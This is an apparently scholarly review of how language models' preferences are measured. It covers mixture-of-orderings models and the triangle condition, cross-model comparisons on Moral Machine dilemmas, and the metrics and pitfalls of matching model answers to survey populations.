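Some mixtures are impossible to distinguish from a single ordering. Suppose one model follows an ordering 60% of the time and its exact reverse 40% of the time. In every pair, the item ranked higher in the first ordering wins 60% of comparisons. A second model has only the first ordering but chooses by coin flip 80% of the time. The higher item wins half of the coin flips and all the other comparisons, or 40% + 20% = 60% of the total. Both models have the same win rates for every pair and an SST deficit of zero, but the first has an effective component count of 1.96 and the second has a count of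 1.

This also holds when the orderings are Bradley–Terry score lists. Reversing every score turns a win rate of σ(d) into 1 − σ(d), and

0.6 × σ(d) + 0.4 × (1 − σ(d)) = 0.4 + 0.2 × σ(d)

which is the MBT formula for one component with α = 0.8. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate the two descriptions, so the prior determines which one the method favours. The difference would still matter to users. The first model gives some of them the opposite of its usual view, while the second mostly guesses.

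As with human annotators, linking several answers could help separate the orderings. Suppose we ask a model for two comparisons in one response. If it uses the same ordering for both, then under the 60–40 mixture both answers follow the first ordering 60% of the time and its reverse 40% of the time. If it picks an ordering independently for each comparison, 36% of responses follow the first ordering twice, 16% follow the reverse twice, and 48% contain one of each. However, the model might make its second answer consistent with its first, which could create an apparent ordering. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent evidence of the components in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

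### The case for one utility function

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a single scale describes large models well. They collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models and found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated when the team changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and when it placed the questions after long software engineering logs.

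"Utility Engineering" explains the effect of presentation order as a way for models to express indifference. When two options were close, GPT-4o tended to pick whichever was labeled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split. Across many models, this averaging made a single scale better at predicting choices that weren't used to fit it, which supports the paper's explanation.

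A 2026 replication gave similar results. Zhou and Ackerman fitted one scale to each of seven newer models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

These results are more compatible with multiple orderings than they may seem. Both teams count a prediction as accurate if the scale picks the more common choice, regardless of how common that choice is. In the 60–40 example, one ordering would score 100% by predicting the majority choice in every pair, even if the model reversed its entire ranking 40% of the time. Chawla and colleagues predict the win rates, which is a more sensitive test.

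The choice of items also affects how rare cycles are. The 500 outcomes include an asteroid devastating the Earth and receiving $10, which makes many of the comparisons easy. A model has more opportunities to be inconsistent when it compares fifty jokes.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the scales predict how well models work. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges, unaware of the promised outcome, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the models to try hard made the judges prefer their work 76.8% of the time, so the tasks left room for improvement.

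### The case that measured preferences are unstable

Khan and colleagues doubt that such measurements describe a stable property of the model. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer scale and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of an answer. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

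Models also compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example in how individualist or collectivist they were. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. Telling it to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed the results for three dimensions.

The researchers then re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

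Both answers can be accurate. A model might be indifferent between two countries and still break ties in a consistent way when it has to choose. Alternatively, developers may have trained the model to give the neutral answer when one is available, whatever else affects its choices. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The seven models in the mixture study had no neutral option either, so their components may partly describe how they break ties.

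Later work has found that the wording of a prompt can create apparent differences between models. Earlier researchers had reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, was much more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the comparison with four OpenAI models and four versions of each prompt. Once the prompt for one dilemma was reworded to remove misleading cues, GPT-4o chose the sacrifice 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did.

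This instability doesn't directly contradict the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found. If a new wording raises every score by 0.2, the scores remain perfectly correlated, but Khan and colleagues would count a shift of 0.2. Correlation is useful for studying how a model ranks items, but the size of the shift matters more when researchers compare a model's answers with a country's.

### A condition that every mixture must meet

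Any mixture of orderings has to satisfy the triangle condition. For any three items,

p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1

The condition holds because an ordering can place C above A only if it also places B above A, C above B, or both. The share of orderings with C above A therefore can't exceed the sum of the shares with B above A and with C above B. Replacing each share with 1 minus the share for the opposite order gives the condition. In a cycle, the three win rates can therefore add up to at most 2, an average of two-thirds.

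| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Left-hand side | Could a mixture produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | Yes |
| 75% | 75% | 40% | 1.10 | No |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.50 | No |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | No |

The first row is a majority cycle that a mixture can produce. The second is the cyclic example from the first section, which no mixture can produce. In the third row, the majorities form no cycle, but the condition still fails. The last row matches the earlier Christmas ornaments example if the person always makes the same choices.

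Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied this idea to people in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They showed that people can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if every ordering they use is transitive. Many experiments designed to make people choose intransitively had produced data that a mixture of transitive orderings could explain. Birnbaum examined their assumption that people draw a new ordering for every choice in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011). This assumption is more natural for a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation, with no memory of the others.

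The triangle condition also applies to noisy choosers. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that comparing randomly varying utilities gives the same choice probabilities as drawing orderings at random, a result known since 1960. Both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models compare utilities this way, and choosing by coin flip is equivalent to an even mixture of an ordering and its reverse. A single scale with noise and an MBT with five components must therefore both satisfy it. The condition can't distinguish between these models, but a clear violation would rule out both.

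With up to five items, some mixture fits if every group of three satisfies the condition, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. With more items, a mixture has to satisfy further conditions.

Wasson and colleagues ran the full test on five language models. Each model judged violations of seven moral principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in total. In 36 sets, the majority choices followed a single ordering, but in only eight did the model follow that ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair. Random majorities among seven items would form a consistent ordering only 0.24% of the time, so 36 of 60 is strong evidence of some structure. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of orderings.

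This test is demanding for models that choose with high confidence. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.08 and the set fails the test. The method also has no sampling error that could explain a small violation.

When they averaged each model's choices over severity and presentation order, four of the five models satisfied both the single-order test and the mixture test. They regard this as an artifact of averaging, partly because the average rankings of three of these models matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. Averaging makes the condition easier to satisfy because it tends to pull win rates towards 50%. But it also removes some of the effect of presentation order, which can itself cause violations. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging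 over the two orders separately at each level of severity would help show how much of the inconsistency comes from order alone.

Chawla and colleagues do not report whether the models' choices satisfy the triangle condition, although their win counts are enough to check it for all 19,600 groups of three in each task. The check would have to allow for sampling error, and it would be particularly useful for the eight cases in which choices violate SST but the method finds only one component. Widespread failures would suggest that these models' choices depend on which two options are compared, in a way that no set of orderings can reproduce.

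## Whether models that rank differently share components

Two models can have opposite aggregate rankings even when they have the same two components and differ only in the weights. Suppose model X follows an ordering P in 70% of its comparisons and the reverse of P in the other 30%, while model Y follows P in 30% and the reverse in 70%. For any pair, the item that P ranks higher wins 70% of X's comparisons but only 30% of Y's. X's aggregate ranking is therefore P and Y's is the reverse of P, which gives a Spearman correlation of −1.

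The correlation makes X and Y look more different than they would seem to a user. If we ask both models the same question once, they give the same answer 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while two separate answers from X agree only 58% of the time. An aggregate ranking shows which item wins more often but not by how much, so a modest difference in behaviour appears as a complete reversal.

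Two models can also have the same aggregate ranking even if their components differ. Suppose model V always ranks three items A ≻ B ≻ C, while model W ranks them B ≻ A ≻ C half the time and A ≻ C ≻ B the other half. W's Borda counts are 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, so its aggregate ranking is the same as V's. But W never uses V's ordering, and its two orderings have a correlation of −0.5.

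With real models, researchers have to infer the components, and win rates alone could not confirm that X and Y share orderings. X could instead be following P and Y the reverse of P, with each deciding by coin flip 60% of the time, and then they would share no ordering. Orderings that aren't mirror images leave more evidence in the data. Chawla and colleagues used their mixture model to look for such orderings in choices about moral dilemmas, and compared the results across models.

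### The Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Awad and colleagues count more than 2.3 million participants, who made about 17 decisions each on average. In every dilemma, a self-driving car will kill one of two groups of one to five characters. The 20 types of character include a girl, a male doctor, a homeless person and a dog.

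Awad and colleagues estimated how much each of nine factors changed a group's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised the chance by 49 percentage points, which means sparing the young about three times in four.

The participants were volunteers, not a random sample of any country. Awad and colleagues think the participants resemble internet users interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. About 493,000 participants also completed a survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

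Countries differed more in the strength of their preferences. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and grouped them by their nine effects, which produced three clusters:

- **Western**, which includes North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern**, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern**, which includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

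A worldwide average hides differences between the clusters. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and physically fit people.

Chawla and colleagues used only dilemmas with one character on each side, which contain 60 combinations of character and crossing signal. They kept the largest set in which a chain of wins connects every item to every other, and drew 50 of its 54 items at random. The six items outside that set are probably the dog and the cat under each of the three crossing signals (none, legal and illegal). If so, the subset leaves out two of the three strongest preferences in the full data, because it has no comparisons between groups of different sizes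 or between people and pets.

On the website that collected the human data, some choices required the car to swerve and others required it to stay on course. The items also leave out this difference, so a participant who disliked swerving might choose different victims in two dilemmas that look identical in the reduced data.

### Components in human choices and in two Gemma models

The three components of the human choices differ in whom they save:

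| Weight | Tends to save | Tends to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | Children and pregnant women | Executives and criminals |
| 26% | Lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives | Children and pregnant women |
| 15% | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |

Chawla and colleagues call the first component "vulnerability-protective" and the second "status-protective". These labels are their interpretation of two lists of scores, and their method does not test whether the lists represent moral outlooks. The first label does fit the worldwide results, in which babies, girls, boys and pregnant women were spared most often.

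The weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, so 26% doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of participants always protect high-status people. People who played many sessions also have more influence on the weights. The public dataset links each person's decisions through anonymous identifiers, so researchers could investigate how individuals choose across dilemmas. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* shows one way to do this. For each of 51,122 people who answered all 13 dilemmas in a session, it builds a moral profile by counting how often their choices followed or broke certain principles.

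The second component may also be partly noise. Chawla and colleagues describe it as inverting the first. If the inversion were exact, the two together would be indistinguishable from a single ordering with 61% of the choices replaced by coin flips. A partial inversion leaves some evidence of a second ordering, but careless clicking, or attention to whether the car swerved, could still account for some of the 26%.

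Gemma 4 31B's single component clearly resembles the largest human one, but not closely. The two correlate at 0.68, which over 50 items means that an item's positions in the two rankings typically differ by 11 or 12 places. Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two main components resembles the vulnerability-protective or the status-protective ordering. One favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing babies in strollers, and both place executives near the middle. Although Google developed both models, their aggregate rankings correlate at only 0.06.

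Chawla and colleagues conclude that the newer, larger Gemma succeeded at alignment where the older one did not. Whether this counts as success depends on what the developer wants, because a model that follows only the most common human ordering leaves out whatever preferences lie behind the other 41% of comparisons. The two models differ in both age and size, so this pair alone cannot show which one produced the change.

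### Four patterns of agreement

To compare models, Chawla and colleagues calculated the correlation between their aggregate rankings, and then between each component of one model and each component of the other. They give examples of four patterns:

| Aggregate rankings | Components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Some pairs disagree | Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B |
| Similar | Some pairs have little in common | Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B |
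| Dissimilar | Some pairs agree | DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B |
| Similar | Similar | Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B |
| Dissimilar | Broadly dissimilar | OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B |

In both of the first two rows, the aggregates agree but the components don't. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B are the real counterparts of models X and Y. Someone who saw only their overall rankings would conclude that they had little in common, but some of their inferred orderings agree.

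The researchers selected these five pairs as illustrations from the 21 possible among seven models, so the examples suggest that each pattern can occur, but not how often it does. Some examples also rely on weak fits, such as those for Qwen 2.5 14B and DeepSeek-R1 14B. Qwen 2.5 14B appears in two of the five pairs, including the only example of disagreement at both levels. The component count for DeepSeek-R1 14B is close to the method's limit.

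A match between two components may also matter little in practice. DeepSeek-R1 14B's components have nearly equal weights of about 20%. If one of them matches a GPT-OSS 20B component with a weight of 25%, and the two models draw their components independently, both will use the matching orderings on the same question only about 5% of the time. Chawla and colleagues account for this in their chart by drawing larger circles for pairs with a larger combined weight.

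### How much overlap chance could produce

Comparing two models with five components each gives 25 pairs of components, and some will correlate by chance. For two unrelated orderings of 50 items, the correlation averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the 25 pairs were independent, the highest correlation among them would average about 0.28.

The Moral Machine items make high chance correlations more likely, because the same character can appear up to three times with different signals. A model that ignored the signals would effectively rank only about 18 characters. The standard deviation of chance correlations would then rise to about 0.24, and the largest of 25 would average nearly 0.5, so a single correlation of 0.4 between two models' components could easily arise by chance.

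The published comparison has no benchmark for how well components would match by chance. Researchers could create one by shuffling the characters in one model's components, keeping each character's signals together, and recording how good the best match is after each shuffle. They would also need to know how much estimation error weakens genuine matches, which they could estimate by fitting the mixture separately to each half of one model's answers and comparing the two sets of components.

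Two models' orderings can correlate well above chance because of one shared preference. Both models might rank people who cross illegally below those who cross legally, but rank children, doctors and everyone else differently. Comparing the orderings separately for legal and illegal crossings would reveal this.

A more direct test would fit all the models at once, with one common set of score lists and separate weights for each model. If the common lists predicted new choices as well as separate lists did, that would be good evidence that the models share components. If they predicted much worse, the similarities between separately fitted components would look superficial.

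Finding that two models share components would not show why they do. The models might have learned from the same text, from similar annotators or from each other's answers, or they might have arrived separately at a common idea, such as protecting children. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 14B with Qwen 2.5 14B could help identify the cause. DeepSeek-R1 14B's full name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, indicates that it is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger R1. If common ancestry produces common components, it should share more of them with Qwen 2.5 14B than with unrelated models of similar quality. The researchers have not independently validated the components, and their largest model has 35 billion parameters, so none of this can be assumed to hold for the much larger models that most people use.

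### Evidence from a wider range of models

Three other projects looked for similarities across more models. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) tested whether different models' choices could come from one scale of values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured how far models' average moral choices were from people's. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' responses to open-ended requests.

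| Study | Models compared | What it compares | Does it measure shared components? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | 7 | Several orderings inferred for each model | Yes, if the mixture model is right |
| Seror | 7, selected from 39 | Whether models' choices fit a single scale together | No, but it tests whether their choices are compatible |
| Takemoto | 75 configurations | Nine average effects, against the human averages | No, only similar outputs |
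| Jiang and colleagues | 25 in the main analysis | The meaning of written answers | No, only similar outputs |

### Choices that could come from one scale

Seror asked models to rate, from 0 to 5, how much they agreed with five moral statements. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model had to pick one of 100 sets of five answers. The sets changed each round, so a model often had to give up its preferred answer on one statement to get closer to it on another. If a model makes these trade-offs using a single scale of values, its choices in different rounds should not contradict each other.

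No model was perfectly consistent, so Seror compared each one with 1,000 simulations that picked sets at random. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of their simulations. Chance would produce about two such models, so the result is evidence of some structure, though not in most models.

To compare the seven models, Seror created 500 artificial datasets, each with about 20 choices from every model. An algorithm then grouped models whose combined choices could come from one scale, with a generous allowance for error. On average, a pair of models landed in the same group in 30% of the datasets. The figure ranged from 24%, for GPT-4 and the small Llama 3.2 1B, to 48%.

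Seror interprets this as a shared core of moral reasoning with some variation around it. The average is weak evidence for a shared core, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. If seven models were split at random into groups of three, three and one, the average pair would be together 29% of the time. Applying the same procedure to models that choose at random would show whether the real models are more compatible than those.

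As Seror points out, two models in the same group can also make quite different choices and still fit the same scale, especially when each contributes only 20 choices and no two contribute the same round. The method doesn't divide one model's choices among several orderings, so a model that switched between two consistent scales would look inconsistent and might fail the first test.

### Larger models and average human choices

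Takemoto used all nine of the Moral Machine's factors, including the number of lives at stake and whether they were humans or pets. The 75 model configurations ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, although the sizes of some commercial models were estimates. Most models judged 10,000 dilemmas, and those that reason before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto calculated the effect of each factor on each model's choices and measured the distance between these nine effects and the human averages.

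Larger models were closer to people. The distance D fell with size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer, particularly among the smaller ones.

This trend does little to explain why the two Gemma models differ. Going from 12 billion to 31 billion parameters would reduce the expected distance by only about 9%. The two studies use different measures, but an aggregate correlation of 0.06 suggests a much larger change, so differences in training probably matter more than size in this case.

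If two models' averages are both close to the human averages, they are also close to each other. But the models don't have to share components, because different mixtures can produce the same averages.

The measure can also penalise a model for agreeing with most people too consistently. A model that always spares the young is further from the human average than a model that spares them 80% of the time, although both side with the majority. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) reports that some models had much stronger preferences than people in the same direction, while others reversed human priorities.

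Takemoto also found that larger models varied less in their distance from people. They may be converging on a common moral profile, or each may be becoming more consistent without adopting the others' values. Takemoto leaves the question open. Fitting mixtures to large and small models from several families could help answer it by showing whether the components become more alike across models or each model just has fewer of them.

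### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Jiang and colleagues studied writing instead of choices. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests based on real users' conversations, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

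For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a more demanding baseline from the original study's data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between models. Some of the effect remained. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. That comparison measures repetition within a model, not agreement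 between models.

Models that give similar answers do not necessarily share components. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% involved weaving. The rest of the variety came from many rare metaphors. Two models can both write mostly about rivers and still choose differently between two other metaphors, because a model's most common answer shows only which metaphor it ranks first.

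Similar answers also do not necessarily mean that models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team measured how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

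## Matching a model to the views of a population

Researchers usually find out whose views a model resembles by asking it questions from an opinion survey. For each question, they turn the model's answers into a distribution over the options and measure how far this distribution is from each group's answers. They then describe the model as reflecting the group whose answers are closest.

### From survey answers to a score

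Two datasets from 2023 set the pattern. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 Pew surveys. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 American demographic groups. For each question, the researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each option's letter, set aside the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They scored the match between two distributions as

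match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

averaged over questions. N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps, for example, counts as 0.2.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the idea to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They used 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which for distributions P and Q is

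√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

where M is the average of P and Q, and each sum runs over the options. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common.

The Wasserstein match depends on the order of the options, but the Jensen–Shannon match does not. Suppose a question's options are, in order, "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", and everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" has a Wasserstein match of 0.67 with the group, and one that always says "not at all" has a match of 0. The Jensen–Shannon match is 0 for both models because neither ever gives the group's answer.

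### What the 2023 studies found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The views of each of the 60 demographic groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained only to predict text came closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models that were further trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

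These differences between groups were fairly small. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a match of 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people. On a question with four options, that gap is less than a fifth of the distance between one option and the next. The lean also varied by topic, and on religion the same model was closer to conservatives.

OpenAI's ada, an early model far less capable than text-davinci-003, had the best match with every ideological and income group. A high score may therefore have little to do with understanding people's opinions.

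Durmus and colleagues found that one Anthropic model's answers to survey questions were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers more similar to opinion in the countries where people speak those languages. The model also put far more of its probability on a single answer than any population did. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

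### Three models and a population split 60/40

Suppose 60% of a population live in the countryside and all answer yes to some question, while the other 40% live in cities and all answer no. Three models face the same question:

- The **majority model** always says yes.
- The **random model** says yes 60% of the time, whoever is asking.
- The **tailored model** says yes to country people and no to city people.

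If users consult each model in proportion to their numbers, the results are as follows:

| | Majority model | Random model | Tailored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is the population's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wasserstein match with the population | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon match with the population | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Users who get the answer they would give | 60% | 52% | 100% |
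| Gap between answers to country and city users | 0 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| Same user gets the same answer twice | 100% | 52% | 100% |

Comparing only the most common answers can't distinguish the three models. Both distance measures separate the majority model from the other two, but give those two a perfect score. To tell those two apart, researchers have to record who is asking or ask twice on behalf of the same person. A survey question alone does neither, and it gives the tailored model no information about the person to tailor its answer to.

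The random model matches the population better than the majority model, but it gives fewer users the answer they would have chosen: 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), compared with 60% for the majority model. A model with two components weighted 60% and 40% could behave like the random model.

The best model depends on the use. Someone simulating a poll would want the random or the tailored model. On a question of fact, the tailored model would give city and country people different answers, at least one of them false. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models that adapt to groups could deepen polarisation, and they do not recommend using their score as a training target.

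### Asking a model to speak for a group

So far the survey questions have mostly measured a model's default answers, the ones it gives without an assigned identity. Researchers can also tell the model to answer as a Democrat or a Russian would. A good imitation shows what the model has learned about a group's opinions, but those opinions may never appear in its default answers.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether describing a group in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that group's views, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and kept the best result for each question. Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups, but models that matched some groups better than others without the descriptions still did so with them.

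Durmus and colleagues found that when a prompt named a country, their model's answers overall became most similar to those of people in that country, though they sometimes relied on stereotypes. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond.

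#### Pew's digital twins

Some companies and researchers now use AI imitations of people in place of survey participants. A Pew Research Center team tested the practice with "digital twins", AI respondents built from the profiles of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

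*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment covered three recent questionnaires with nearly 300 questions, and the estimated shares were off by about 12 percentage points on average. On an evenly split question, a random sample of 11 people would be about as accurate. Adding more twins would not remove the error, because it comes from the model, not the sample size. The review also describes a study with more favourable results, in which models predicted the overall results of several Pew surveys better than historical averages did, though the models' errors differed by party.

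The method may cause part of the exaggeration. Pew drew one answer per twin, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) notes that this can make an attitude that is common in a group look nearly unanimous. Suppose 70% of a group agree with a statement and the model knows only which group each twin belongs to. If it gives every twin the most likely answer, 100% of the twins will agree. Drawing answers at random according to the model's probabilities would preserve the split only if those probabilities were close to 70% and 30%.

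#### When the survey average does better

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Ratto asked the models to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other people.

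A model can lose to the average for different reasons. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, say yes. The average is 60%, which is off by 20 points for each group. Here are two models that do worse:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average error | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 80% | 40% | – | 40 points |
| Survey average for both | 60% | 60% | 20 points | 0 points |
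| Model with the wrong overall level | 55% | 15% | 25 points | 40 points |
| Model that exaggerates | 100% | 10% | 25 points | 90 points |

The model with the wrong overall level reproduces exactly how the groups differ. A researcher who knew that the real average was 60% could correct the model's estimates by adding its differences of +20 and −20 points to that average.

Ratto's other results suggest that this correction would often fail. The models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and they rarely got right which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

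*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested the correction directly. It measures an estimate's accuracy by the number of real group members who would have to be polled to match it. In recent polls divided by party, the overall result alone was as accurate as polling 11 members of a group. Adding the differences predicted by Mistral-Small-24B raised this number to 13, a change within the margin of error, while adding those predicted by the smaller OLMo-3-7B lowered it to 6. For 20 groups in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the overall result was as accurate as polling 36 members, and adding either model's predicted differences did not improve it. Without the overall result, the models' answers were as accurate as polling between 3 and 8 people.

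Comparing a model with the survey average is a demanding test, because the average is known only after the survey has been run. But the comparison shows that a good overall score is little evidence that a model captures differences between groups. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), models often came close to each group's answers by staying near the centre of the survey. The study scores models on accuracy, on how much their answers vary between groups, and on whether the answers vary in the right pattern. The pattern score was the weakest of the three in 159 combinations of model and test conditions, and accuracy was never the weakest.

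A model can also estimate the difference between two groups accurately while misjudging the level of each group. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) used two methods to question DeepSeek about younger and older people in France. One method missed the difference between the age groups by only 0.06 but their average levels by 0.69. The other missed the difference by 0.62 and the levels by 0.31. The better estimate of the difference may have been luck, because it relied partly on conditions that yielded few valid answers.

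A model can reproduce every group's answer to every question and still misrepresent which views people hold together. If 60% of people support each of two policies, the supporters may be largely the same people or only partly overlap. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared respondents simulated by 28 models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, and found that the simulations distort the relationships among 52 attitudes.

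### Effects of answer order and format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that many apparent matches have nothing to do with opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. All the models were strongly biased toward the letter "A", and the smaller ones tended to choose it almost regardless of the question.

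The researchers then averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Answers from models trained only on text became spread almost evenly across the options. Answers from models with further training varied more, but were not consistently closer to people's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census answers than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

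A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. A model that answers a yes-or-no question by flipping a coin shares no opinion with any group, but it has a Wasserstein match of 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.60 with one that splits 90 to 10.

The census questions ask about things like sex, health insurance and employment, so a model has no true answer to give and an even spread might be reasonable. But the researchers found the same pattern in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The text-only models had seemed to represent moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics best, and these groups had the most even answers in their categories. The least even answers came from people over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models had seemed to represent badly. This may also explain ada's high scores.

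Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they reordered the options. That check does not answer the objection, because how evenly a group divides does not depend on that order. The objection is weaker for some of the larger models. On the OpinionQA surveys, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models followed the pattern only after the researchers averaged over option orders.

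Later studies have changed how they question models and what they compare the answers with. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that asking a model to estimate a group's whole distribution of answers works much better than asking for a single answer. However, this method measures how accurately the model can describe the group. A model could correctly estimate that 40% of people oppose a policy and still answer in favor of it every time someone asks for its view.

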